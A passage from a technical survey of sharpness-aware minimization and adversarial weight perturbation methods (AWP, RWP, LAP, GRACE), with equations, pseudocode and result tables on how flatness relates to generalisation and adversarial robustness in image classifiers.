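The smaller feature grows faster while $N$ is below $\rho(\mu_1+\mu_2)$. With $\mu = (1, 2)$ and $\rho = 1$, the rates at $N = 2.5$ are 0.6 for the smaller feature and 0.4 for the larger one. $N$ rises as the weights grow, and at $N = 4$ the rates are 0.75 and 1. The network therefore relies on the smaller feature first and shifts to the larger one later. If training continues until the loss reaches zero, the classifier points in the same direction as the one gradient descent finds.

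SAM and gradient descent can differ considerably here when training stops, even though both approach the same classifier in the limit, so an analysis of only that limit would miss the difference. Moon and colleagues attribute the difference to SAM's division by the gradient's length, which has the strongest effect when the gradient is small.

SAM behaves less predictably when the limit applies to the largest change in any single weight. In the two-layer network, a coefficient then shrinks to zero if its weights start below $\rho$ and grows if they start above it. If only the minor feature's weights start above $\rho$, the network ends up relying on that feature alone. With three or more layers, a wider range of starting points leads to minor features. This sensitivity could be harmful because a minor feature may be noise. The networks studied have no nonlinear layers, so the exact order of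 learning may not carry over to image classifiers. Experiments on real data did agree with the general pattern.

### Why SAM resists wrong labels

SAM improves accuracy most on data with many wrong labels, but flat minima are unlikely to explain these gains. Baek, Kolter and Raghunathan (2024) point out in *Why is SAM Robust to Label Noise?* that accuracy on such data peaks well before the loss converges, when the network has not yet reached any minimum.

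The perturbation changes an example's gradient in two ways, through the error in the predicted probabilities and through the Jacobian $J$, the matrix of score derivatives. Functional-SAM treats these two factors separately.

An example's error determines how much it contributes to the update. A two-class classifier might give a correctly labelled example an 88% probability for its label and a mislabelled example only 12%. Their errors are then 0.12 and 0.88, so the mislabelled example contributes much more. If SAM computes a separate perturbation for each example and this lowers the score for each label by 1, the errors become 0.27 and 0.95. The contribution of the correctly labelled example more than doubles, while that of the mislabelled one rises by only 8%. In logistic regression, SAM therefore gives correctly labelled examples relatively more influence.

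The same reweighting occurs in deep networks, but it does not explain SAM's advantage there. When Baek and colleagues removed the reweighting and kept only the change in the Jacobian, accuracy did not visibly fall. In a two-layer linear network, the change in the Jacobian acts like a penalty on the hidden layer's outputs and the last layer's weights. Applying similar penalties directly to deep networks recovered most of SAM's benefit with less computation. These results are strong evidence that SAM's resistance to wrong labels does not require a search for flat minima.

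The result also matches a finding from language-model pretraining, where Functional-SAM, which kept only the change in the Jacobian, did better than plain SAM. However, the two studies concern different problems, since memorising wrong labels was not the main difficulty in pretraining.

### Flat minima that generalise badly

Wen, Li and Ma (2023) show in *Sharpness Minimization Algorithms Do Not Only Minimize Sharpness To Achieve Better Generalization* that whether the flattest solutions generalise well depends on the data and the architecture, even for two-layer ReLU networks. In some settings, they prove that flatness implies good generalisation. In others, some of the flattest networks generalise badly, and algorithms that minimise sharpness also fail to generalise. In others still, such bad solutions exist but the algorithms find networks that generalise well, so flatness alone does not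 explain their success there.

The last case is the most informative about SAM because good and bad solutions there are equally flat, so flatness cannot explain why SAM reaches a good one. Some other property of the training process must favour it. The evidence that SAM succeeds in this setting is experimental, and Wen and colleagues do not identify the other property.

Schliserman, Vansover-Hager and Koren (2026), in *Flat Minima and Generalization*, prove that flat minima can generalise badly even when the loss is convex and smooth. They define flatness very strictly, requiring the loss to be exactly zero everywhere within a distance $r_0$ of the minimum. In this setting, gradient descent and SGD with a suitable learning rate are known to generalise as well as possible.

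The construction relies on weights that, by chance, have no effect on the training loss. Suppose each example is a list of $2^n$ random bits, one per weight, and a weight affects the loss on an example only if its bit is 1. With $n$ training examples, the chance that a particular weight's bit is 0 in all of them is $2^{-n}$, so the chance that this happens for at least one of the $2^n$ weights is about 63%. Giving such a weight a large value doesn't change the training loss, but it raises the loss on about half of all new examples. The resulting minimum is perfectly flat on the training set but generalises badly. The same training loss also has a sharp minimum that generalises perfectly. It lies at the edge of a flat region, so moving outward raises the loss immediately.

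Good flat minima exist in this example too, and an algorithm might find those. Schliserman and colleagues therefore also analysed gradient descent on SAM's stated objective, where each update uses the exact worst point within $\rho$. This method does converge to a flat minimum, but they construct a case in which its expected loss on new data exceeds the best possible by at least a constant times

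$$\alpha^2(\rho-r_0)^2\,T$$

after $T$ steps, provided that the radius is sufficiently larger than the flat region. Although the training loss is already zero at the weights, the worst point lies outside the flat region, where the gradient is not zero. Each update therefore moves the weights by about $\alpha(\rho-r_0)$ in a new direction that the training data do not constrain. The individual steps are small, but together they carry the weights far enough to give a high loss on new examples.

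Ordinary SAM may not reach a flat minimum. For example, a loss could be zero for $w$ between −0.5 and 0.5 and equal $\tfrac12(|w|-0.5)^2$ outside that range. With $\rho = 0.1$ and a learning rate of 0.1, SAM moves from $w = 0.51$ to 0.499, which is in the flat region but only 0.001 from where the loss begins to rise. The gradient there is zero, so SAM has no direction for its perturbation and stops. If it used the exact worst point within distance $\rho$ instead, it would keep moving $w$ inward until it was about 0.1 from the edge. Schliserman and colleagues prove that SAM can stop at a sharp minimum in this way even when a flat one is available. They also construct a case without a flat region in which SAM reaches zero training loss but generalises much worse than SGD.

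These results are worst cases and do not suggest that SAM usually does worse than SGD on real data. The proofs of poor generalisation need a number of weights that grows exponentially with the size of the training set, with more than $10^{15}$ weights for 50 training examples. The results still rule out any general proof that minimising sharpness improves generalisation, even for convex losses. A proof that SAM helps must therefore assume something about the data or the network, as the signal-and-noise model does.

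### Where the explanations agree and fall short

The explanations overlap, since in all of them the perturbation acts most strongly on whatever dominates the current gradient. This is the steepest direction in a valley, the noise in the patch model, and the largest feature in the two-layer linear network. A single update could therefore both reduce curvature and change what the network learns. This would explain why flatter minima and better accuracy often appear together without one causing the other.

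None of the theories explains the whole pattern of SAM's successes. The curvature theorems cover the full training set and single examples, but not ordinary mini-batches. The theories of feature learning concern either early training or all of training, whereas on clean images SAM helps most at the end. Using SAM only in the last few epochs on data with many wrong labels would help to distinguish between the theories. If this also recovered most of the benefit there, it would mean that SAM can undo memorisation as well as prevent it.

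SAM also keeps most of its benefit when it perturbs only the normalisation layers, which contain a small fraction of a network's weights. These theories give no reason to expect this, because their simplified networks have no such layers. In language-model pretraining, by contrast, plain SAM lowered the curvature but slightly raised the loss. The patch model can explain why SAM brings little benefit when a network sees each example only once and has little chance to memorise it, but not why SAM makes the result worse. Singh and colleagues' distinction between the two parts of the curvature addresses that failure, but it does not explain why a few epochs are enough for image classifiers.

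## Perturbing the weights during adversarial training

In every training step, adversarial weight perturbation (AWP) perturbs the images to increase the loss, as adversarial training does, and also perturbs the weights, as SAM does, before computing the gradient for the update. Wu, Xia and Wang introduced it in 2020, in *Adversarial Weight Perturbation Helps Robust Generalization*, after finding that the weight loss landscape of an adversarially trained network becomes sharper as its robust generalisation gap grows.

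### How the landscape changes during robust overfitting

Adversarial training minimises the average worst-case loss $L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w)$ over the weights $w$. Wu, Xia and Wang plotted $L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w+\alpha d)$ against the distance $\alpha$ for a random direction $d$. They scaled each filter of $d$ to the size of the matching filter in the network, so that networks whose weights differ only in scale give similar curves. Ten random directions also gave similar curves.

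They trained a PreAct ResNet-18, a ResNet-18 with normalisation and activation placed before each convolution, on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs. Robust test accuracy peaked at epoch 103, soon after the first cut in the learning rate. Until then the curves were flat and the robust generalisation gap was small. Afterwards the curves became steeper as the gap widened. Sharpening and robust overfitting also began together in other runs, at around epoch 10 on SVHN, after epoch 120 with a learning rate that fell gradually, and near epoch 175 with one that rose first and then fell. This makes a coincidence unlikely but does not show that sharpness causes the gap. A low learning rate could produce both, because it lets training settle in sharper minima and fit the training images more closely.

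Two earlier studies looked for this link and did not find it. They attacked the images once, at the original weights, and reused them at every other point of the curve. At new weights, a reused image is only one of the versions the attacker may choose, so its loss cannot exceed the worst-case loss. The curve from reused images therefore meets the true curve at $\alpha = 0$ and lies on or below it everywhere else, which makes the landscape look too flat.

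A classifier with two input pixels shows how misleading it can be to reuse an attack after the weights change. Let its score for the correct class be $w_1x_1+w_2x_2$, and let the attacker change each pixel by up to $\epsilon$. The strongest attack lowers the score by $\epsilon(|w_1|+|w_2|)$. At the weights $(1, 0.1)$ this is $1.1\epsilon$, and the attacker achieves it by lowering both pixels. If the second weight moves to $-0.2$, the strongest attack raises the second pixel instead and lowers the score by $1.2\epsilon$. The old attack lowers it by only $0.8\epsilon$, so reusing it makes the classifier look less vulnerable when it has become more vulnerable.

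Repeating the attack at every point is slow. One curve took about two hours on a single graphics processor, and a surface over two random directions took about four days.

### One step of AWP

AWP adds the sharpness to the adversarial loss and minimises the sum. If $v$ is the change to the weights, the sharpness is $L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w+v)-L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w)$, so the sum is simply $L_{\mathrm{adv}}(w+v)$. With $v_l$ and $w_l$ for the parts of $v$ and $w$ that belong to layer $l$, the full problem is

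$$\min_w\;\max_{\|v_l\|\le\gamma\|w_l\|}\;\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\ell(f_{w+v}(x_i'),y_i).$$

Each image has its own perturbation, but all images share the same $v$. In practice, AWP computes $v$ for one batch at a time. In pseudocode, with learning rate $\alpha$:

```
repeat until training ends:
    draw a batch B of training examples
    x'     ← B after a ten-step PGD attack at w       (10 backpropagations)
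    g      ← gradient of the loss on x' at w          (1 backpropagation)
    for each layer l:
        v_l ← γ · ‖w_l‖ · g_l / ‖g_l‖
    g_pert ← gradient of the loss on x' at w + v      (1 backpropagation)
    w      ← w − α · g_pert                           (starts from w, not w + v)
```

The constant $\gamma$, typically between 0.1% and 1%, limits how far each layer may move relative to its own size. A fixed distance would be too long for layers with small weights and too short for others, and it would be open to the rescaling objection. In the two-weight model $a\cdot\mathrm{relu}(bx)$, where each weight is a layer, a limit of $\gamma$ allows $ab$ to grow by up to a factor of $(1+\gamma)^2$ at every point with $ab = 1$. The relative limit does not resolve the objection for rescalings of single channels within a layer.

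If $\epsilon$ is zero, the attack leaves the inputs unchanged and AWP becomes a form of SAM with a differently shaped neighbourhood. SAM limits the perturbation of the whole network with one radius, so layers with large gradients are perturbed most. AWP perturbs every layer by the full amount allowed for that layer. The rest of the update is the same.

The pseudocode computes the adversarial images at $w$ and reuses them at $w+v$, the same shortcut that spoiled the earlier plots. This seems to do little harm in training, where $v$ is very small. When Wu, Xia and Wang attacked the images again at $w+v$ and recomputed $v$, for two or three rounds in total, robust accuracy improved only slightly. Taking five or ten uphill steps for the weights instead of one made almost no difference, as in the experiments with SAM.

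AWP adds proportionally much less computation to adversarial training than SAM adds to ordinary training. An ordinary training step takes one backpropagation, and SAM doubles that. A step of adversarial training with a ten-step attack already takes eleven, so the extra one for AWP adds about 9%. The measured increase in training time was about 8%.

### Robust accuracy with and without AWP

The table gives results for the PreAct ResNet-18, averaged over five runs. Robust accuracy is measured against a 20-step PGD attack. "Best" is the highest robust accuracy at any point in training, "last" is the robust accuracy after 200 epochs, and clean accuracy is that of the best checkpoint. In the rows marked "length", the attacker's change to the whole image can have a length of at most 128/255. In the other rows, the attacker can change each pixel value by at most 8/255.

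| Dataset and limit | Best, plain | Best, AWP | Last, plain | Last, AWP | Clean, plain | Clean, AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, per pixel | 53.36% | 59.12% | 44.49% | 55.87% | 92.18% | 93.85% |
| CIFAR-10, per pixel | 52.79% | 55.39% | 44.44% | 54.73% | 85.57% | 82.00% |
| CIFAR-100, per pixel | 27.22% | 30.71% | 20.82% | 30.28% | 56.33% | 54.19% |
| SVHN, length | 66.87% | 72.57% | 65.03% | 67.73% | 93.69% | 95.95% |
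| CIFAR-10, length | 69.15% | 72.69% | 65.93% | 72.08% | 89.57% | 90.18% |
| CIFAR-100, length | 41.33% | 45.60% | 35.27% | 44.66% | 62.65% | 65.07% |

On CIFAR-10 with the per-pixel limit, AWP raises robust accuracy at the last checkpoint by 10.3 points, but early stopping would achieve most of that without AWP. The fair comparison is between the best checkpoints, where AWP gains 2.6 points. Cutout, mixup and penalties on large weights gave no comparable gain in this setting. Mixup did best of the three, with a robust accuracy of 52.87% at its best checkpoint. AWP lowers clean accuracy by 3.6 points in the same setting and by 2.1 points on CIFAR-100, but raises it on SVHN and under the length limit.

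AWP also works with other forms of adversarial training, the best known of which is TRADES. Plain adversarial training looks only at the attacked image. TRADES divides the loss into a term for accuracy on the original image and a term for stability under attack:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[\ell(f_w(x_i),y_i)+\beta\max_{\|x_i'-x_i\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\mathrm{KL}\big(f_w(x_i)\,\|\,f_w(x_i')\big)\Big].$$

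The KL divergence measures how far the predicted probabilities shift when the attacker alters the image, whether or not the original prediction was correct. A larger $\beta$ favours robust accuracy over clean accuracy. AWP moves the weights in the direction that raises the sum of both terms.

Wu, Xia and Wang trained WideResNets on CIFAR-10 with five methods and tested them against AutoAttack as well as PGD. MART gives more weight to images that the network misclassifies. Pre-training starts from a network already trained on other images. RST adds 500,000 unlabelled images, with labels predicted by an ordinary network.

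| Method | Clean | Clean with AWP | PGD-20 | PGD-20 with AWP | AutoAttack | AutoAttack with AWP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.07% | 85.57% | 56.10% | 58.14% | 52.60% | 54.04% |
| TRADES | 84.65% | 85.36% | 56.33% | 59.27% | 53.08% | 56.17% |
| MART | 84.17% | 84.43% | 58.56% | 60.68% | 51.10% | 54.23% |
| Pre-training | 87.89% | 88.33% | 57.37% | 61.40% | 54.92% | 57.39% |
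| RST | 89.69% | 88.25% | 62.60% | 63.73% | 59.53% | 60.05% |

AWP improves every method's robust accuracy under AutoAttack, by 0.5 to 3.1 points, so its gains do not depend on a weak attack. The stronger test matters because it can change which method looks better. Without AWP, MART beats plain adversarial training by 2.5 points under PGD-20 but trails it by 1.5 points under AutoAttack. AWP helps RST least, raising its robust accuracy by half a point while lowering its clean accuracy by 1.4 points.

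### Random weight noise

Perturbing the weights with random noise would avoid AWP's extra backpropagation, and the PAC-Bayes argument behind AWP concerns the average over random noise. Wu, Xia and Wang therefore compared the two. In an adversarially trained network, random noise clearly raised the adversarial loss only at $\gamma = 1$, when it was as large as the weights. AWP raised the loss more with $\gamma = 0.005$, a perturbation 200 times smaller.

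Much of the difference comes from the high number of dimensions. In a space of ten million dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient, so to first order a random step typically changes the loss by about 1/3,000 as much as a step of the same length along the gradient.

Making the noise larger does not solve the problem. Training with random noise left robust test accuracy almost unchanged up to $\gamma = 0.3$. From about 0.6, the noise flattened the loss landscape but made the network hard to train, and robust accuracy fell on training and test images. On clean data, random perturbations also helped SAM much less than gradient-based ones, though they had some effect.

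### Why the flattest network is not the most robust

Robust test accuracy equals robust training accuracy minus the robust generalisation gap. Flatness is associated with a small gap, but robust test accuracy is still low if robust training accuracy is low.

Wu, Xia and Wang found that the flattest loss landscape did not give the highest robust test accuracy. When they compared plain adversarial training, early stopping, TRADES, MART and RST, early stopping had the flattest landscape and the smallest gap between training and test robust accuracy, but not the best robust test accuracy. It had ended training when robust training accuracy was only about 60%, some 20 points below the level reached later in training. With AWP, a large perturbation ($\gamma = 0.02$) gave the flattest landscape but lowered robust accuracy on both training and test images, so the best $\gamma$ is a compromise between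 flatness and fit.

This also limits what the correlation between flatness and the gap can prove. Any method that keeps a network from fitting its training images closely will shrink the gap, and the looser fit alone may flatten the landscape. The stronger evidence for AWP is that its best checkpoint beats that of plain adversarial training, which slower fitting would not explain.

### Which examples should drive the perturbation

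AWP chooses the weight perturbation that raises the average loss of the whole batch. To test whether every example should influence the perturbation, Yu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Weight Perturbation for Adversarial Training*, perturbed the weights using only attacked training images whose loss fell within a certain range. Using low-loss images was enough to prevent robust overfitting, while using high-loss images did not prevent it and lowered robust accuracy. They conclude that robust overfitting comes from memorising the easy, low-loss images.

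Ordinary AWP may concentrate on the wrong images. Images that the network already misclassifies contribute most to the gradient, as mislabelled examples do in ordinary training, so they tend to dominate the weight perturbation.

The method that follows from this finding, robust weight perturbation (RWP), sets a threshold $c_{\min}$ and works as follows:

1. Attack the batch with ten-step PGD, as in AWP.
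2. Select the images whose loss at the current perturbed weights is at most $c_{\min}$. If there are none, stop perturbing.
3. Move the weights in the direction that raises the loss of the selected images, and rescale the perturbation to its permitted size.
4. Repeat the selection and the move up to ten times, then update the original weights with the gradient at the perturbed ones.

For CIFAR-10, Yu and colleagues set the threshold at a cross-entropy of 1.7, which corresponds to a probability of 18% for the correct class, so it excludes only images on which the network does badly. Early in training, most losses are above the threshold and the perturbation hardly moves the weights. RWP can take considerably longer than AWP because ten moves require 21 backpropagations per step instead of 12, though it often stops before the tenth.

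With a PreAct ResNet-18 under PGD-20, the best robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 52.32% for plain adversarial training, 55.54% for AWP and 58.55% for RWP. RWP led AWP by 1.7 points on SVHN and by 0.3 points on CIFAR-100, where the lead is about as large as the margins of error. The table shows results for a WideResNet-34-10 on CIFAR-10. The C&W attack uses the difference between the score of the correct class and the highest other score, instead of the cross-entropy.

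| Training | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain adversarial training | 86.52% | 55.47% | 54.51% |
| The same with AWP | 85.67% | 58.57% | 55.78% |
| The same with RWP | 86.86% | 62.87% | 56.62% |
| TRADES | 84.42% | 56.05% | 53.67% |
| TRADES with AWP | 84.55% | 59.20% | 55.92% |
| TRADES with RWP | 86.14% | 60.45% | 58.07% |

RWP has higher clean accuracy than AWP with both plain adversarial training and TRADES. Its advantage in robustness is less certain with plain adversarial training, where it beats AWP by 4.3 points under PGD-20 but by only 0.8 under C&W. Most of the apparent gain therefore depends on PGD's use of the cross-entropy, which Croce and Hein had identified as a weakness. The improvement is more convincing with TRADES, because RWP's lead is larger under C&W (2.2 points) than under PGD-20 (1.3 points).

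### Weight perturbation against catastrophic overfitting

Networks trained with single-step FGSM can lose all their robustness to PGD within a few updates. Lin, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Layer-Aware Analysis of Catastrophic Overfitting*, looked for the layers where this collapse begins. They trained a PreAct ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation limit of 16/255, twice the usual one, and added random noise to the weights of one layer at a time. When the network was most robust, it was less sensitive to noise in the early layers than in the late ones. As the collapse began, the early layers became sensitive first, and afterwards they were far sharper than the late layers. The largest singular values of the early layers, which measure how strongly a layer can amplify a signal, nearly tripled.

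Lin and colleagues suspect that a few large weights in the early layers act as shortcuts that let the network withstand FGSM without becoming robust. To test this, they deleted weights from the first five layers of a collapsed network. Deleting the largest 10% lowered accuracy under FGSM by 22 points and raised accuracy under PGD to 2.65%. Deleting small weights had almost no effect, and deleting large ones from the last four layers had less effect than deleting them from the first five. The experiment connects the resistance to FGSM with these weights. It is weaker evidence that they cause the collapse, since accuracy under PGD remained very low.

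Their remedy, layer-aware adversarial weight perturbation (LAP), differs from AWP in three ways. It perturbs early layers more than late ones. In a network with $L$ layers, the relative size of the perturbation in layer $l$ is

$$\lambda_l = \beta\left(1-\left(\frac{\ln l}{\ln(L+1)}\right)^{0.3}\right),$$

where $\beta$ now stands for the size in the first layer. With 17 layers, the second layer gets 35% of that, the fifth 16% and the last less than 1%. LAP also obtains the image perturbation and the weight perturbation from the same backpropagation. Training with FGSM needs two backpropagations per step, so AWP would add half as much again, whereas LAP adds none. Finally, LAP does not return to the original weights. It applies the update at $w+v$, so the perturbations accumulate.

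The table gives robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 under AutoAttack after 30 epochs, without early stopping. "Random start" adds noise of up to $\epsilon$ to the image before the FGSM step, and "strong noise" adds up to $2\epsilon$. GradAlign, from *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, makes the loss closer to linear around each image.

| Training | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 | Seconds per epoch |
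|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 0.00% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| FGSM with LAP | 41.24% | 15.17% | 7.12% | 11.8 |
| FGSM, random start | 42.88% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| The same with LAP | 43.14% | 15.69% | 8.04% | 11.8 |
| FGSM, strong noise | 44.21% | 18.58% | 0.00% | 11.0 |
| The same with LAP | 44.97% | 19.55% | 8.85% | 11.8 |
| GradAlign | 44.76% | 19.07% | 6.71% | 36.1 |
| Ten-step PGD | 46.37% | 21.98% | 10.88% | 59.1 |

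LAP prevents the collapse in every case and adds about 7% to the training time. Where FGSM does not collapse without it, LAP improves accuracy by less than one point, and ten-step PGD is always more accurate. LAP's $\beta$ also needs tuning for each attack limit. With a random start, the best value was 0.002 at 8/255 and 0.3 at 32/255.

Ordinary AWP ended with 0.00% robust accuracy at 16/255, even after a search for the best perturbation size. When Lin and colleagues changed it so that the weights stayed at the perturbed point, robust accuracy was 12.53%, although clean accuracy fell to 30.00%. LAP still reached 11.22% robust accuracy with random directions in place of the gradient. Adversarial directions are therefore not essential here, although they are when AWP is used against robust overfitting. Keeping the early layers perturbed seems to matter more than searching for the worst nearby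 loss.

### Fine-tuning vision-language models

Adversarial training from scratch is less common for large models that match images with text, such as CLIP. Researchers instead fine-tune a published model, which creates a conflict between accuracy on the new task, accuracy on other kinds of images, and robustness to attacks. In *The Geometry of Robustness*, Chopra, Halbe and colleagues (2026) address all three with a method called GRACE.

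GRACE freezes CLIP's weights and trains only low-rank corrections (LoRA), which keeps the model close to its starting point. It also adds an adversarial weight perturbation, which is a product of two thin matrices. The rank of this product, which determines how many independent directions the perturbation can use, varies by layer. Chopra and colleagues found that the average curvature per weight differs more than tenfold between CLIP's layers, so they give the highest rank to the 20% of layers with the most curvature. They estimate curvature from squared gradients because they need only to order the layers by curvature.

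A further penalty acts on the model's internal representation of each image. GRACE computes one vector for the original image, one for the attacked image and one for the image under perturbed weights, and penalises the volume that the three vectors span. This volume is zero when all three match, but also when only two match, however far away the third is, so a low penalty does not guarantee a stable representation.

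In the main experiment, a CLIP vision transformer learned the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 4/255. TeCoA and PMG-AFT are earlier methods of adversarial fine-tuning. "Other versions" is the average result on newly collected photographs, sketches and artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes.

| Model | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, attacked | Other versions, clean | Other versions, attacked |
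|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP without fine-tuning | 63.35% | 0.00% | 55.58% | 0.00% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.86% | 0.00% | 55.98% | 0.00% |
| TeCoA | 52.54% | 24.40% | 37.18% | 17.26% |
| PMG-AFT | 58.20% | 26.80% | 41.63% | 18.87% |
| GRACE | 74.21% | 25.44% | 54.41% | 20.55% |

GRACE is about as robust as the earlier methods and far more accurate on clean images, beating PMG-AFT by 16 points on ImageNet. The robust accuracies are probably too high for all methods, because the test used only one of AutoAttack's four attacks, the cross-entropy attack.

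It is harder to tell how much of this is due to the weight perturbation. The adversarial score in the published comparisons averages accuracy on three groups of attacked images with accuracy on unmodified but difficult photographs, so even CLIP without fine-tuning scores 8.8%. LoRA fine-tuning alone scored 8.2%. Adding the weight perturbation raised this to 17.2% with the same rank in every layer and to 22.2% with ranks that followed the curvature. But the loss with the weight perturbation also includes the attacked images, so the increase from 8.2% to 17.2% may come largely from adversarial training itself. TeCoA with LoRA scored 22.5% without perturbing the weights, though its clean accuracy on ImageNet was only 60.0%. The increase from 17.2% to 22.2% is better evidence for adapting the perturbation to each layer, since only the ranks changed.

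GRACE's largest Hessian eigenvalue, which measures the loss's steepest curvature, was also less than half that of ordinary fine-tuning. TeCoA's eigenvalue was only about 12% higher than GRACE's, although TeCoA's clean accuracy on ImageNet was more than 20 points lower.

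## Whether flat weights alone protect against perturbed inputs

AWP perturbs images and weights together, whereas SAM perturbs only the weights. If flat weights alone made a network robust, SAM would be a defence that needs far less computation than adversarial training and usually raises clean accuracy instead of lowering it.

### Why tolerance of weight changes might extend to inputs

A linear layer multiplies its input $x$ by a weight matrix $W$. A change $\delta$ to the input and a change $\Delta$ to the weights each add a term to the output:

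$$W(x+\delta) = Wx + W\delta, \qquad (W+\Delta)x = Wx + \Delta x.$$

Wei, Zhu and Zhang (2023) argue from this similarity in *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Alone can Improve Adversarial Robustness* that training against weight changes should also help against input changes. For a single input, the two terms $\Delta x$ and $W\delta$ are equal if $\Delta = W\delta x^\top/\|x\|^2$, a weight change of length $\|W\delta\|/\|x\|$. If the loss stays low under every weight change of this length, it also stays low under the attack $\delta$.

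In a real network, weight changes correspond less closely to input changes. The weight change needed to reproduce an attack differs from image to image, while SAM uses one perturbation for a whole group of images. A convolutional layer also applies the same few weights at every position, so there may be no weight change that reproduces a given attack.

### One robust feature and many weak ones

Wei and colleagues support the argument with a model in which labels $y$ are 1 or −1. Each example has one robust feature, which equals $y$ with probability $p$ and $-y$ otherwise. It also has $d$ weak features, each drawn from a normal distribution with mean $\eta y$ and standard deviation 1, where $\eta$ is small. An attack that shifts every feature by at most $\epsilon$ cannot change the sign of the robust feature, but it can change the mean of each weak feature from $\eta y$ to $(\eta-\epsilon)y$.

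A linear classifier gives each weak feature a weight of 1 and the robust feature a weight of $w$. The most accurate choices of $w$ without and with an attack are

$$w^* = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2\eta}, \qquad w_{\mathrm{adv}} = \frac{\ln p - \ln(1-p)}{2(\eta-\epsilon)}.$$

With $p = 0.9$, $\eta = 0.1$ and 100 weak features, $w^*$ is about 11. This classifier is right on 93.0% of clean examples and on 87.8% under an attack with $\epsilon = 0.05$. Adversarial training doubles $w$ to 22, which raises accuracy under attack to 90.1% but lowers clean accuracy to 91.1%.

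SAM selects the $w$ with the highest accuracy after the most harmful change to $w$ of at most $\rho$. Accuracy has a single peak at $w^*$ and falls more steeply when $w$ is too small than when it is too large. A value slightly above $w^*$ therefore has the highest worst-case accuracy, so SAM relies more on the robust feature than ordinary training does.

The published estimate of this shift is too large. Wei and colleagues give SAM's choice as $w^*(1+\tfrac23\rho^2)$ for small $\rho$, but partway through their proof a factor $e^{-w^2/(2d)}$ becomes $e^{-w^2}$. With the original factor, the same steps lead to

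$$w_{\mathrm{SAM}} \approx w^*\left(1+\frac{\rho^2}{3d}\right).$$

In the example above, even $\rho = 1$ raises $w$ only from 10.99 to 11.02. The model also perturbs only this weight, whereas SAM perturbs all of them. The model therefore shows the direction of the effect but cannot explain the size of the gains in real networks.

### SAM under small attacks

Wei and colleagues trained PreAct ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-100 with SGD or SAM, without adversarial examples, and compared them with adversarially trained networks. The table gives averages over three runs. The attack is ten-step PGD, with a limit on either the change to each pixel value or the total length of the change.

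| Training | Clean | 1/255 per pixel value | 2/255 per pixel value | Length 16/255 | Length 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 76.9% | 13.6% | 1.7% | 44.5% | 21.2% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.1 | 78.0% | 19.6% | 3.0% | 51.5% | 27.2% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 78.7% | 28.3% | 6.5% | 57.0% | 36.2% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 73.1% | 60.4% | 46.6% | 67.4% | 61.5% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 60.4% | 55.1% | 50.4% | 57.0% | 54.3% |

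SAM with $\rho = 0.4$ doubles robust accuracy at 1/255 and raises clean accuracy by 1.8 points. Doubling the attack limit to 2/255 removes most of this protection. The adversarially trained networks are much less accurate on clean images but lose far less accuracy as the attack grows stronger. On CIFAR-10, SAM raises robust accuracy from 39.6% to 56.1% at 1/255 and from 8.9% to 15.6% at 2/255.

Ten-step PGD can overestimate robustness, so these figures need a check with a stronger attack. Zhang, He and colleagues (2024), in *On the Duality Between Sharpness-Aware Minimization and Adversarial Training*, provide one in a larger study of the same question. They ran AutoAttack on PreAct ResNet-18s with a length limit of 32/255:

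| Training | CIFAR-10, PGD | CIFAR-10, AutoAttack | CIFAR-100, PGD | CIFAR-100, AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGD | 41.5% | 31.7% | 17.0% | 11.4% |
| SAM, ρ = 0.4 | 58.6% | 51.8% | 31.8% | 25.4% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 79.7% | 79.5% | 53.8% | 52.4% |

AutoAttack lowers SAM's robust accuracy by about seven points, but SAM's lead over SGD stays about the same on CIFAR-100 and grows on CIFAR-10. A weak attack therefore does not explain the gain. In their introduction, Zhang and colleagues compare SAM's 25.4% with 3.4% for Adam, which makes the gain look larger than the comparison with SGD does.

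However, the AutoAttack test's length limit of 32/255, or about 0.13, is very small. An attack that changes all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 1/255 has a length of 0.22. Changing them all by 8/255, the usual limit, gives a length of 1.74, about fourteen times the AutoAttack test's limit.

The benefit also varies with the network. SAM raised robust accuracy under AutoAttack by 11.9 points for the ResNet-18, but by only 2.4 for a WideResNet and 2.9 for a small vision transformer. The ResNet-18 result is for $\rho = 0.1$, so a larger radius might have helped the other networks more. Differences between neighbouring radii are uncertain, because the paper reports SAM's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 with $\rho = 0.3$ as 47.8% in one table and 57.8% in another. On Tiny ImageNet, robust accuracy was 2.5% with SGD, 10.3% with SAM and 27.7% with adversarial training, but adversarial training cut clean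 accuracy from 57.4% to 32.3%.

SAM also helped against attacks that do more than add small numbers to pixels. On CIFAR-100, accuracy under StAdv, which distorts the geometry of the image, rose from 14.5% to 29.4%. Under Pixle, which rearranges pixels, it rose from 1.8% to 5.4%, close to the 7.3% achieved with adversarial training. Zhang and colleagues also fine-tuned a small language model and attacked it by replacing words in film reviews. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, SAM reduced the success rate of one attack from 22.7% to 17.1% and that of a stronger attack from 84.1% to 74.5%.

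On CIFAR-10 images corrupted with noise, blur or weather effects, however, SAM averaged 32.6% accuracy, below SGD's 34.9%. Adversarial training at 8/255 did much worse than either, with 15.7%. Vision transformers trained with SAM, by contrast, had improved considerably on ImageNet-C.

### Flat regions where the network is confidently wrong

SAM's gains do not show that flatness itself makes a network robust, since SAM also changes which features a network learns. Walter, Adilova and colleagues (2024), in *The Uncanny Valley*, examined flatness directly by measuring it along the path of an attack. They split the network into a feature extractor $\phi(x)$ and a last layer with weights $w$, and used a simplified form of relative flatness:

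$$\kappa = \|w\|^2\,\|\phi(x)\|^2 \sum_j p_j(1-p_j),$$

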